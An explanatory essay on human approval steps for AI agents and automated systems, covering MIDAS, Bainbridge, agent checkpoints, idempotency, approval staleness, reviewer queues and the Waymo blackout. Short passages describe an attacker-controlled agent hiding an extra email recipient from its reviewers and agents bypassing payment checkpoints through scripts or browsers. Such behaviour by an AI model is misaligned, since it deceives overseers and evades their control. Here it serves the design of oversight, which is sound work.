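# Adding human oversight to autonomous systems, compared with adding autonomy to human-supervised ones

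## What are the two ways of putting a person in charge of an automated system?

Automated systems now pay bills, flag benefit claims as fraudulent, drive taxis and fly aircraft for most of a journey. The organisations that run them usually want a person in charge, and there are two ways to arrange this. In a *retrofit*, they add human oversight to a system that was built and deployed to run alone. In the *supervised-first route*, they start with people making the decisions and give the machine authority in stages, as its performance justifies it. Both may look the same from outside, with a program that makes proposals and a person who has an "approve" button.

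What an organisation adds in a retrofit is most often an *approval step*, a point where the system must stop and may act only after a person says yes. The state of Michigan had to add one to MIDAS, the software with which its unemployment agency looked for fraud. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, recount how MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody was checking, charged people with fraud and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. No human being took part at any stage. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. After a class action the state agreed, in 2017, to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Where a human reviewer had already taken part, 44% of the alleged frauds turned out to be mistaken, which is a great deal better and still terrible. (The cases that reached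 a reviewer may have differed from the others, so the reviewers need not have caused the whole gap.)

Here is a simpler example with invented figures. A company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to pay its suppliers. The agent pays 480 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 60 an hour. It gets 1% of them wrong, about five a day, by paying twice, paying the wrong amount, or sending the money to a fraudster's account. The owner has let the agent run for a while and now wants a person to approve each payment before the agent sends it. A careful check takes five minutes and catches 80% of the errors.

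The same company could have reached the same agent by starting with a clerk who pays every invoice by hand. Software then fills in the payment form, and the clerk checks and sends it. After some months, the company lets the software pay small invoices from long-standing suppliers without the clerk's approval, and the clerk still checks and sends the rest.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

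Engineers and lawyers describe the person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is *in the loop* when a person must act before each decision takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In *fully autonomous* operation, nobody is in either position. The owner of the invoice agent wants to move from fully autonomous operation to having a human in the loop. The spread of AI agents tends to move people in the opposite direction. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute observed on the institute's podcast that once AI systems act on their own recommendations, the person moves from in the loop to on it.

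The term "in the loop" has no settled definition. Crootof and her co-authors apply it to anyone who can intervene in a particular decision, including people who do so badly and many whom others would place "on the loop". They chose this broad definition because they want to study the humans whom the law actually puts in the loop. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Union's expert group on AI instead defined the term in its ethics guidelines as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", which a person may have and never use.

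Writers on weapons have also disagreed over these terms. Human Rights Watch defined an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and fires under an operator who can override it, but it classed such a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a difference. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the US Defense Department's directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with and without a supervisor. A reader can therefore learn rather little from the label alone. The meaning also depends on which loop a speaker has in mind. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, makes this point about decisions that range from strategy to split-second operations. Similarly, a finance director who sets the invoice agent's spending limit every quarter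 is in the loop for the limit, but she is neither in nor on the loop for the 480 payments that go out on a Tuesday.

### Oversight and control

*Oversight* means watching and judging what a system does, while *control* means being able to change what happens. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulators for using the two words interchangeably, and they separate them largely by timing. Control works before or during operation and prevents failures. Oversight works afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. An approval step is therefore a form of control, while an accountant who reads the payment log at the end of the month is exercising oversight. She may find every bad payment made that month, but too late to stop any of them. Manheim and Homewood accept that some oversight is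 preventive, but add that it can't prevent anything unless somebody also has control.

People can also have power over a system without being able to see what it is doing. When the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the operators could control the reactor's cooling. But *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a control room with no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically.

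The person in charge may also have too little time to act. Crootof and her co-authors report that American road-safety investigators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot handed the car back to the driver less than one second before impact, leaving the driver formally in full control for that fraction of a second. People on the loop constantly face milder versions of this problem. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* mentions boredom, the speed and scale of the system, and network delays when the supervisor is far away.

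### What the person is there to do

People often want a human in the loop for different reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for that human, some of which have little to do with good decisions, such as slowing a fast system down or protecting somebody's job. Four purposes are common for approval steps.

The obvious one is catching errors. For that the person needs to be able to spot a mistake and to alter the result.

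Authorising consequential acts, unlike preventing unintended harm, concerns who has the right to decide. A company might want a director to sign off any payment above a million even if its agent had never made a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the human who prevents unintended harm to aviation and the human who authorises to the debate about autonomous weapons. Users of AI agents now have both jobs, usually alongside their own work.

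Another reason to put a person in charge is to have someone to hold responsible. Crootof and her co-authors think this is legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person becomes what Elish named a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a crash and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's opening example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, faced possible charges of manslaughter. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that the law tends to look for a human scapegoat, even though many failures of such arrangements lie outside that human's control.

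Finally, the people affected by a decision may want to appeal to a person who can hear their side, explain the outcome and reverse it. An appeal can come afterwards, so a machine can still make every initial decision.

A step may serve one of these purposes but not another. If the person who approves the company's invoices does so without looking, which is called *rubber-stamping*, she catches no errors, but the company knows whom to blame because every payment carries an authorised employee's name. If she checks each payment carefully, she still can't help a supplier whose invoice the agent refused, because she never sees refusals. Similarly, in Michigan, a reviewer who reads the file may correct a false finding of fraud, but a claimant who never saw the questionnaire still hasn't had a chance to give their side.

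Laux said that, in empirical studies, people tend to trust an AI system more when they learn that a human is in the loop. If that human is ineffective, the added trust is misplaced, and the approval step has made matters somewhat worse.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that a person cannot simply be "in charge" of a machine. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She began with the designer, who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates whatever he can. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that he could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

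Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Someone who has spent years watching the automatic system may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall things more easily when they use them often. They acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and a classroom is a poor substitute for that.

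Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time. They also need more skill than on an ordinary day, because a takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, yet they have had less practice.

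Watching an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log helps less than managers hope, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

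Her deepest objection, which is separate from the problem of attention, is that the company asks the operator to check a system it installed because the system does the job better than the operator. A computer that follows fully specified rules takes more into account, and faster, than any person can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should override the computer's. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She suggested, among other things, making the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient, and letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

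The paper's argument rests on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to a desk job. Paying an invoice takes no fine motor skill. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a payment can wait a few hours, unlike a problem on an aircraft. But the rest fits the invoice approver closely. If she last handled a supplier's account two years ago, she may have forgotten that it always bills in two parts. She will see ninety-nine good invoices for every bad one. And if the company bought the agent because it matches documents better than clerks do, she may wonder on what grounds she should overrule it.

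Mitchell and colleagues think that the irony holds for AI agents in general and that long use of agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They argue this in a position paper and describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that a retrofit is harder than the supervised-first route. "Harder" should mean that it takes more redesign, staff or time to end up with a person who can change the outcome and does so when it is wrong. There are two reasons to expect this. Manheim and Homewood want developers to plan supervision when they draw up a system's requirements, and a retrofit by definition comes after that stage. The supervised-first company also already has a clerk who knows the suppliers and software that waits for her.

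However, the problems Bainbridge described also arose in systems that were not retrofits. Former manual operators were watching many of the automated plants of her day, so those plants had started with people in control and added automation later. She reported a worry that such plants were relying on skills that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have. A retrofit may also have an advantage, because a company that has run its payment agent for a year and kept the records can find out which invoices the agent gets wrong before deciding where to put a person.

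## Why can a running autonomous system not simply be made to wait for approval?

A programmer can make an agent stop before it pays by marking its payment function as needing approval. The pause causes problems because the surrounding code was written on the assumption that the program would run without stopping.

Suppose a printing firm's invoice for €4,200 reaches a company's payment agent at ten in the morning. The agent reads the email, finds the matching purchase order, enters the invoice in the ledger, looks up the firm's bank account, tells the firm that its money is on the way, and pays. This takes about a minute. With an approval step, the money has to wait until a reviewer gets to the invoice at two in the afternoon.

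### Finding the decision

An agent of this kind runs in a cycle. The language model reads everything that has happened so far and proposes a *tool call*, a request for another program to do something such as look up a supplier or send money. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. No line of the program corresponds to the decision whether to pay the printing firm. The agent matched the invoice to a purchase order in one call and settled the bank account in another. The call that sends the money only carries out those choices, so it will look normal even if the agent picked the wrong supplier record earlier.

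That last call is still the natural place for a checkpoint, because no money moves before it. But the agent may be able to reach the bank without its payment tool, by writing and running a script on a command line or by using a browser that is logged in to the bank's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, points out that a click carries little meaning in itself but may confirm a destructive operation. Approval tools also have gaps. According to *Human-in-the-loop*, the approval guide for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, a developer can require approval for commands that run on a local machine but not for commands in a hosted environment.

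The remedy is *complete mediation*, the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder included it in 1975 among the eight design principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pictured a wall around the object, with one door and a guard at the door. Here the wall has to surround the bank account, and the guard has to stand where the agent can't reach him. An instruction in the agent's prompt to "always ask before you pay" doesn't provide this protection, because it relies on the same model whose errors the reviewer is supposed to catch.

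Saltzer and Schroeder also described what the company needs, a *protected subsystem*. This is a program that alone has direct access to something and that other programs can use only through fixed entry points. The company would take the bank password away from the agent and give it to a small payment program that sends money only after a reviewer approves. A script or browser session without the password could then not send money. In a retrofit, somebody first has to find every copy of that password, and after a year of unsupervised running there may be one in a forgotten script that pays the rent.

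The owner may not be able to change the agent, because another company sells it as a finished product. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a checkpoint for this case in *KAIROS*. They run the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and put a monitor on its only connections to the outside. The monitor handles tool calls and scripts written by the agent the same way, because both end in the same file and network operations. It adds about two milliseconds to each operation.

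This helps with retrofits, but something still has to work out which messages need approval, since a payment at the boundary is just a message to some address. Hempel and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, focusing on agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. When the monitor refused everything its written rules did not permit, the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% when it ran with no monitor. When a language model decided the doubtful cases, the figure rose to 85.1%. A single checkpoint is therefore feasible even around an unmodified agent, and most of the work then goes into specifying which actions it should allow.

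### Stopping and starting again

While the printing firm's invoice waits four hours for approval, the agent must keep its *state*, which includes the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and the step it has reached. If the state exists only in working memory, a restart during the wait erases it. The software therefore has to save the state to disk and rebuild the agent from it when the answer comes.

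LangGraph, a framework for building agents, does this for the developer. A call to its interrupt function saves the state and waits for an answer, indefinitely if need be. But LangChain, the company that makes it, warns that a resumed program reruns the whole *node* in which it stopped, rather than continuing from the same line. A node is one step of the program, as divided by the developer. Suppose one node handles two invoices from the printing firm. It pays the €90 invoice, which needs no approval, and then stops to ask about the €4,200 one. When the reviewer says yes, the node starts again and pays the €90 a second time.

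*Idempotency* prevents this. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to zero is idempotent, but subtracting €90 from it is not. Programmers usually make a payment idempotent by attaching a key to it, such as the supplier's number joined to the invoice number. The payment program keeps a list of the keys it has already processed and ignores any request that repeats one. The key has to come from the invoice, because if the agent generates a new key on every attempt, the program will treat the repeat as a new payment.

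LangChain also advises putting actions with outside effects after the pause, or in a separate node. This is easy enough in a new program. But a developer who asked about it on LangChain's forum, in a post titled *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, already had nodes whose early part was meant to run exactly once so that a person could verify the work. To make sure that part still ran only once, the team would have to split those nodes in two, which the developer called "ceremony forced by the runtime". A retrofit is likely to need a lot of this splitting, because the original programmer had no reason to divide the work at the points where a person would later step in.

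An approved payment can also be sent twice. If the program crashes after the bank has accepted the order but before the agent has recorded it, a retry will send it again. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, runs its coding agents. After some runs were interrupted, the company adopted rules that allow for any step running more than once. Each agent looks for an existing result before it writes a new one, and labels its records so that a repeat run will recognise them. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising agents' actions, also uses up the approval before the tool runs. After a badly timed crash, the agent must then ask the reviewer again, which is better than paying twice.

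Unlike LangGraph, OpenAI's toolkit resumes a run where it left off. But during a long wait, the company using it may change the model, the prompt or the tools, so that the saved state no longer matches the program. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state. For the JavaScript edition of the toolkit, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* suggests keeping the old and new versions installed side by side.

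The agent can keep working during those four hours. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent is told that approval is pending and does other work until the answer arrives. Hempel and colleagues let the agent continue the same task, with its file changes going into a copy that the monitor can later apply or discard. The monitor can hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in result, but if the agent needs the real reply, it has to wait. Using a stand-in result works only if the monitor also holds the later effects that depend on it. If the result shows that the printing firm has been paid, for example, the agent will email the firm to say so, and the monitor must hold that email until the reviewer has answered.

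### When the yes is out of date

When the reviewer approves the payment at two o'clock, the decision is based on what the agent knew at ten. In between, the printing firm may have sent a corrected invoice for €3,900, a colleague may have paid the original by hand, or other payments may have emptied the account. Security engineers call this weakness *time of check to time of use*, meaning that a program checks that something is true but acts on it after it has stopped being true.

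Facts that an agent relies on can change between its steps even when no human is involved. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated tasks of the kind that office and banking agents do. In 56 of them, the correct sequence of tool calls relied on some fact staying the same between one call and a later one. Those are the tasks where the weakness could occur; when an agent carried out the tasks, 12% of its runs contained it. In one of the simulated settings, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.7 seconds. A four-hour wait for approval would be about 8,500 times as long. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

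Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap between a check and the action that depends on it to 0.07 seconds by combining the two calls into one. This is impossible when a reviewer has to think between the calls. A retrofitted system can instead run a new check after the reviewer approves, and combine that check with the payment in a single call.

The payment itself may also change during the wait, for example if the resumed agent composes the call again and writes a different amount. European rules for online payments address this by tying the code that a payer enters to the amount and payee that the payer saw, so the code becomes void if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that approvals of agents' actions should work the same way. They audited ten *runtimes*, the software that executes agents, and could measure in eight whether the action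 stayed fixed after approval. In four of those eight, it could still change. A simple defence, which *Agent-First Tool API* also describes, is to save the complete call at the pause and execute the saved copy instead of asking the model again.

Pang and colleagues treat an approval as a receipt that the system can spend once. It records who approved, which action, on what target, for which version, within what scope, and when. The receipt is valid only if all of the following hold:

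- the person is on the list of approvers
- the target and the version are the current ones
- the action lies within the scope
- nobody has used the receipt before
- it has not expired

MewDesign introduced this lock after code had changed between an approval and its use. When another change later arrived after approval, the system rejected both the old approval and the old test results. Five pieces of work reached the lock; three went on to a test release and two stopped. This is a company's account of its own product, with too few cases to show how often the lock fails. Pang and colleagues also concede that a change can still happen between the last check and the write.

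None of this helps with the corrected invoice. The agent pays exactly what the reviewer approved, €4,200 to the same account, but the amount is wrong because the facts have changed. LangChain advises developers to re-read prices, stock or policy after a long pause. For the company, that means recording the facts the approval depended on: the invoice is still the latest one, nobody has paid it, the bank details are the same, and the account holds enough money. The unsupervised agent didn't need this list because it looked everything up moments before it paid. If one of the facts has changed, the invoice should go back to the reviewer. Approvals should also expire, because the list will be incomplete. The time limit should depend on how long invoices wait, since a limit shorter than the wait makes reviewers approve the same invoices twice.

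### Refusal and silence

An agent that has always run alone has never had a person refuse its actions. Its payment tool reported either success or a technical fault, and the sensible response to a fault is to try again or find another way. If a refusal looks like a fault, the agent may well respond the same way. OpenAI lets the reviewer send the model a message with the refusal, and *Agent-First Tool API* returns the refusal with the reviewer's reasons. A message such as "Refused: the firm has sent a corrected invoice" gives the agent information it can act on.

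By the time the reviewer refuses, the agent has also recorded a debt of €4,200 in the ledger, closed the purchase order and emailed the printing firm to promise payment. If these steps had all taken place in one database, a programmer could have grouped them into a *transaction*, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. But a ledger, a mail server and a bank do not share a database, and nobody would want to lock all three for four hours. The usual substitute is a *compensating transaction*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Here, the agent books a reversing entry, reopens the order and writes to the firm again.

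Compensation does not erase the original actions. The ledger now shows two entries where there should be none, and the printing firm has read the first email and may have counted on the money. Someone also has to write a compensating action for every step that can precede a refusal, and make each one idempotent, because it can crash halfway like any other step. It often takes less work to reorder the steps so that the agent sends no email and closes no order until it has approval. This requires redesigning the process, though for an invoice the redesign is modest.

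A request may go unanswered because the reviewer is ill or has left the company. LangGraph would then wait indefinitely. AWS's guidance for running agents on its cloud, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe action, "typically blocking the operation". Saltzer and Schroeder gave the reason for blocking by default. If a mechanism that has to grant permission is faulty, it will tend to refuse, and people will soon notice and complain, whereas a faulty mechanism for spotting forbidden cases will tend to let them through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

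With blocking as the default, the printing firm gets its money a day or two late, but a welfare claimant could be left without money for rent. Somebody therefore has to decide, for each kind of action, what the system should do when nobody responds. Michigan's MIDAS software went ahead with the deductions in that case.

A vehicle in traffic has no such option. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres every second, so a remote reviewer who needs five seconds to understand the scene has let it travel 70 metres. Withholding permission does not hold the car still. Braking is itself an action, and in a tunnel or on a level crossing it may be the worst one available. The car therefore needs a safe response that it can carry out with no human answer, such as slowing down and pulling over, and a person can approve only what comes after that, for example whether to cross a solid line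 to get round a parked lorry. An approval step presupposes some state in which the system can safely wait. An unpaid invoice has one by nature, while the designers of a car have to build one. (Sorting actions by how far one can reverse them is a design question for a later section.)

### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer receives a request to approve a payment of €4,200 to an account ending in 7731. To decide properly, she would need to compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and to know which account the firm has used before and the date of any change to it. The agent may have read and discarded some of this information, and may never have fetched the rest. Nobody asked it to assemble a case for a human reader. Any records it keeps are probably logs for programmers looking for faults.

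AWS lists showing reviewers only the proposed action as a common mistake. It advises companies to store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences before notifying anyone, and to highlight the key factors because the raw material is too long to read. In a retrofit, this may be the largest piece of work, since someone has to find out what a good clerk looks at. The agent may also need access to records it never used.

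The easy alternative is to let the agent describe its own action. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as reviewers. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent, which an attacker controlled, added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but all 15 refused when they saw a card that separate software had produced from the actual call, listing both recipients. Across all the attacks in this part of the study, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

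No people took part in this experiment, so it cannot show how many hidden recipients a human reviewer would spot. The agents were also lying on purpose, and an agent that only makes mistakes will not leave out the damning detail every time. In either case, no reviewer, human or otherwise, can object to something that is missing from the request, so the summary on the reviewer's screen should come from the call that will run, with the agent's comments shown separately and labelled as the agent's.

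A faithful summary tells the reviewer what the agent will do, but she may also want to know why. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model writes it the same way it writes everything else, with no guarantee that the stated reasons produced the action. For example, the agent may write that the amount matches the purchase order when it took the order's details from the supplier's own email, so the two were bound to match. Storing the model's intermediate reasoning, as AWS recommends, gives the reviewer more to read, but that text comes from the same model, so the purchase order itself is better evidence.

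Software cannot determine whether the reviewer judges well. *Agenra* includes mathematical proofs about how its approval mechanism behaves, but it still relies on the reviewer's judgment. The mechanism checks that an approval exists and that the system uses it up, but not whether the approval was right.

### Requests that pass from one agent to another

Larger systems divide the work among several agents. Suppose a main agent asks a payments sub-agent to "settle the account" with the printing firm, and the reviewer approves the request. The sub-agent pays the €4,200, but it also finds and pays an older invoice for €1,100 that the company has been disputing for months. The reviewer may have thought she was approving a payment, but she had approved delegating the account to the sub-agent.

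In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can require approval for calling a sub-agent and, separately, for the tools that the sub-agent uses. All the requests go to the same place for a person to answer. This protects the company only if the developer requires approval for the sub-agent's tools too. A reviewer can also approve more than she intends. One option approves a tool for the rest of the run, and when an agent operates a computer's screen, a single approval can cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking.

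When one agent sends another a request, the receiving agent has to decide whether an approval it did not witness covers that request. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, points out that the identifier in an approval record is just a name the requesting agent gave to its own call, so the record alone doesn't show what the person approved. The protocol therefore checks whether the tool and the exact contents of the call match what the person approved. Even so, if the printing firm sends two invoices for €4,200 in the same month, the two payment calls may be identical, and one approval would then cover both. To prevent this, *PCM* requires either something unique in each request, such as a request number, or a grant with limits and an expiry date.

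### What a supervised system already has

The clerk's form-filling software, from the supervised-first route, already has most of this in place because it could never act without her. Money can leave the bank account only through her login. A half-finished payment is saved as a draft in the accounts system, so it can wait over a weekend. If she refuses a payment, she deletes the draft and has little else to undo, because the software has not contacted anybody. When she is ill, no payments go out. The purchase order and the delivery note are already on her screen because she needs them to do her job.

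Her head start has limits. A draft written on Friday can be out of date by Monday. Once the company lets the software pay small invoices by itself, payments can reach the bank by a second route, and the software needs idempotent payments and a list of facts to re-read, just as the retrofitted agent does. If the software later starts to delegate to sub-agents, her experience with forms won't settle what her approval covers.

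Developers can also plan for human oversight in a system that is autonomous from the start. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a specification that lists an application's human checkpoints alongside its agents, tools and data. It also proposes a separate layer of software to control what passes between them, including delegated tasks. The prototype demonstrates only selected parts of this design. Still, the proposal suggests that some of the clerk's advantage comes from early planning, and that a company could gain that part without starting from manual work.

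Engineers who build agents today may find the whole list outdated, because their frameworks have a built-in way to pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in production relied on some form of approval while running. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program, can wait for hours or days without using any computing power, keeps its time limits through a crash, and cancels the action if the reviewer refuses or the time runs out. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives an example of an expense approval, very similar to the invoice, that can wait for months.

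This reply is correct about saving the state, keeping time and returning the answer to the right place, and a company that writes its own code for these tasks is probably wasting money. If the agent already runs on such a framework, adding the pause may take one line of code. If it doesn't, the company first has to move the agent to one, which means splitting it into steps that can stop and restart.

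No framework can do the rest, because it depends on facts about the company. Somebody has to find every route to the bank, decide which steps may safely run twice, list the facts to check again before paying, write the reversing entries, and work out what the reviewer needs on her screen. This work is easy to overlook because a demonstration of the new approval step will go well without it. In a demonstration, the reviewer approves within seconds and nothing changes while the system waits.

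## How much review capacity does an approval step need?

After this work, the company can send a payment to a reviewer and act safely on her answer. But there are 480 payments to review each day. A careful check takes five minutes, so checking them all takes 40 hours. The company therefore needs five reviewers, each working an eight-hour day, to approve the work of one agent.

*Review capacity* is the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. One careful reviewer can handle 96 payments a day. If the company employs only her and wants every payment out the same day, she has one minute for each, including the time to open the file.

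It isn't obvious that she should hurry. Suppose she picks 96 payments at random, checks each for five minutes and lets the other 384 go. She then sees a fifth of the errors and catches 80% of those, or 16% of the total, which is less than one of the day's five bad payments. A one-minute look at everything does better than this if it catches more than 16% of the errors. It may well do so for wrong amounts, which she can find by comparing two numbers, but not for a fraudster's bank account, which may take a phone call to the supplier. (She could also spend her five minutes on the riskiest payments instead of random ones, an option that belongs with the designs in a later section.)

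### How long a payment waits

These sums treat the day as one block of work. In practice payments arrive unevenly, and a reviewer with nothing to do at ten can't use that time to check an invoice that arrives at eleven. The simplest model of a queue allows for this. Let λ be the average number of payments that arrive in an hour, and μ the number the reviewer could finish in an hour if she never ran out of work. The average time between a payment's arrival and her answer is then

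W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula applies to one reviewer who takes payments in the order they come, and only if μ is larger than λ. It assumes that payments arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that the length of a check varies at random, with many short checks and a few long ones. Nobody withdraws a payment from the queue, and W is an average over a long run. With 60 payments arriving an hour, the model gives these results:

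| Average time per check | Checks possible per hour (μ) | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 120 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 seconds | 75 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 57 seconds | 63.2 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 59 seconds | 61.0 | 98% | 59 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 100% | no stable length; the queue keeps growing |

A reviewer who spends 57 seconds on each payment can cut the average wait from 19 minutes to four by spending nine seconds less on each. Suppliers and managers will notice the shorter wait the same day, but an error she misses by hurrying may not be found until the next audit, if ever. Anyone who judges the approval step by its queue will therefore push her to go faster. A later section describes how hurried reviewers come to approve everything.

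For the same reason, five careful reviewers are not quite enough. Together they can check 60 payments an hour, and 60 arrive each hour, which is the case in the last row of the table. With a sixth reviewer, the multi-reviewer version of the model gives an average wait of about three minutes before a check begins. Each reviewer is then idle for a sixth of the day. The queue would not stay short without this idle time, though it will look like waste to whoever sets the budget.

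In a real office, W can be lower or higher than the model predicts. If every check took exactly 57 seconds, W would be 10 minutes instead of 19. A day that starts with an empty queue may also end before the queue has grown to its long-run average. But an agent's requests probably bunch more than the model assumes, because the agent may read the whole night's email at eight in the morning.

### When many requests come at once

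Suppose the reviewer takes 48 seconds to check an invoice, so she can comfortably handle the usual 60 an hour. Then a large customer's project ends, and 300 invoices arrive in one hour. She checks 75 of them, leaving 225. Ordinary invoices keep arriving at 60 an hour, so only 15 of her 75 hourly checks reduce the backlog, and clearing it takes 15 hours, almost two working days. An invoice that arrives just after the surge waits three hours. If unanswered requests lapse after two hours and the agent submits them again, the resubmissions add to the backlog.

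She could clear it in under four hours by dropping to 30 seconds a check. If a second reviewer joined her as the surge ended and worked at the original speed, it would take two and a half hours. A little extra staff therefore solves the problem, provided somebody notices the surge and has a trained person free at that moment. With invoices, failing to do this would mostly just annoy some suppliers.

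### The San Francisco blackout

The robotaxi company Waymo had a surge of this kind in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than the workers could answer them.

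The company says these workers, whom it calls remote assistance agents, only give advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer questions from the cars, do not watch them continuously, and cannot overrule the driving software, which may reject their suggestions. But a car that had asked about a dark traffic signal did not move until somebody answered, so the confirmation worked as an approval step for that decision.

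According to Waymo's (2026) answers to the state regulator, some traffic signals had gone dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about three, the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about five, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. At about 5:55, the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, a figure the company had withheld as confidential at a hearing three weeks earlier. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

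The figure of 1,593 appears to be a count of stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is almost twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the Saturday before. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Firefighters had to move a car near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge that Waymo describes, so the backlog can't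 explain all the incidents.

A second queue then formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers at the city's emergency call centre phoned it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor ended up texting the company's chief executive the locations of stuck cars, sending five messages in three hours. The hotline had already failed on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency and got no effective response.

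Outsiders can't work out how many agents would have been enough, because the calculation needs the rate of requests and the time each one takes. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to say how often their remote workers step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo's published staffing figure is for February 2026, not the night of the blackout. Waymo then had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

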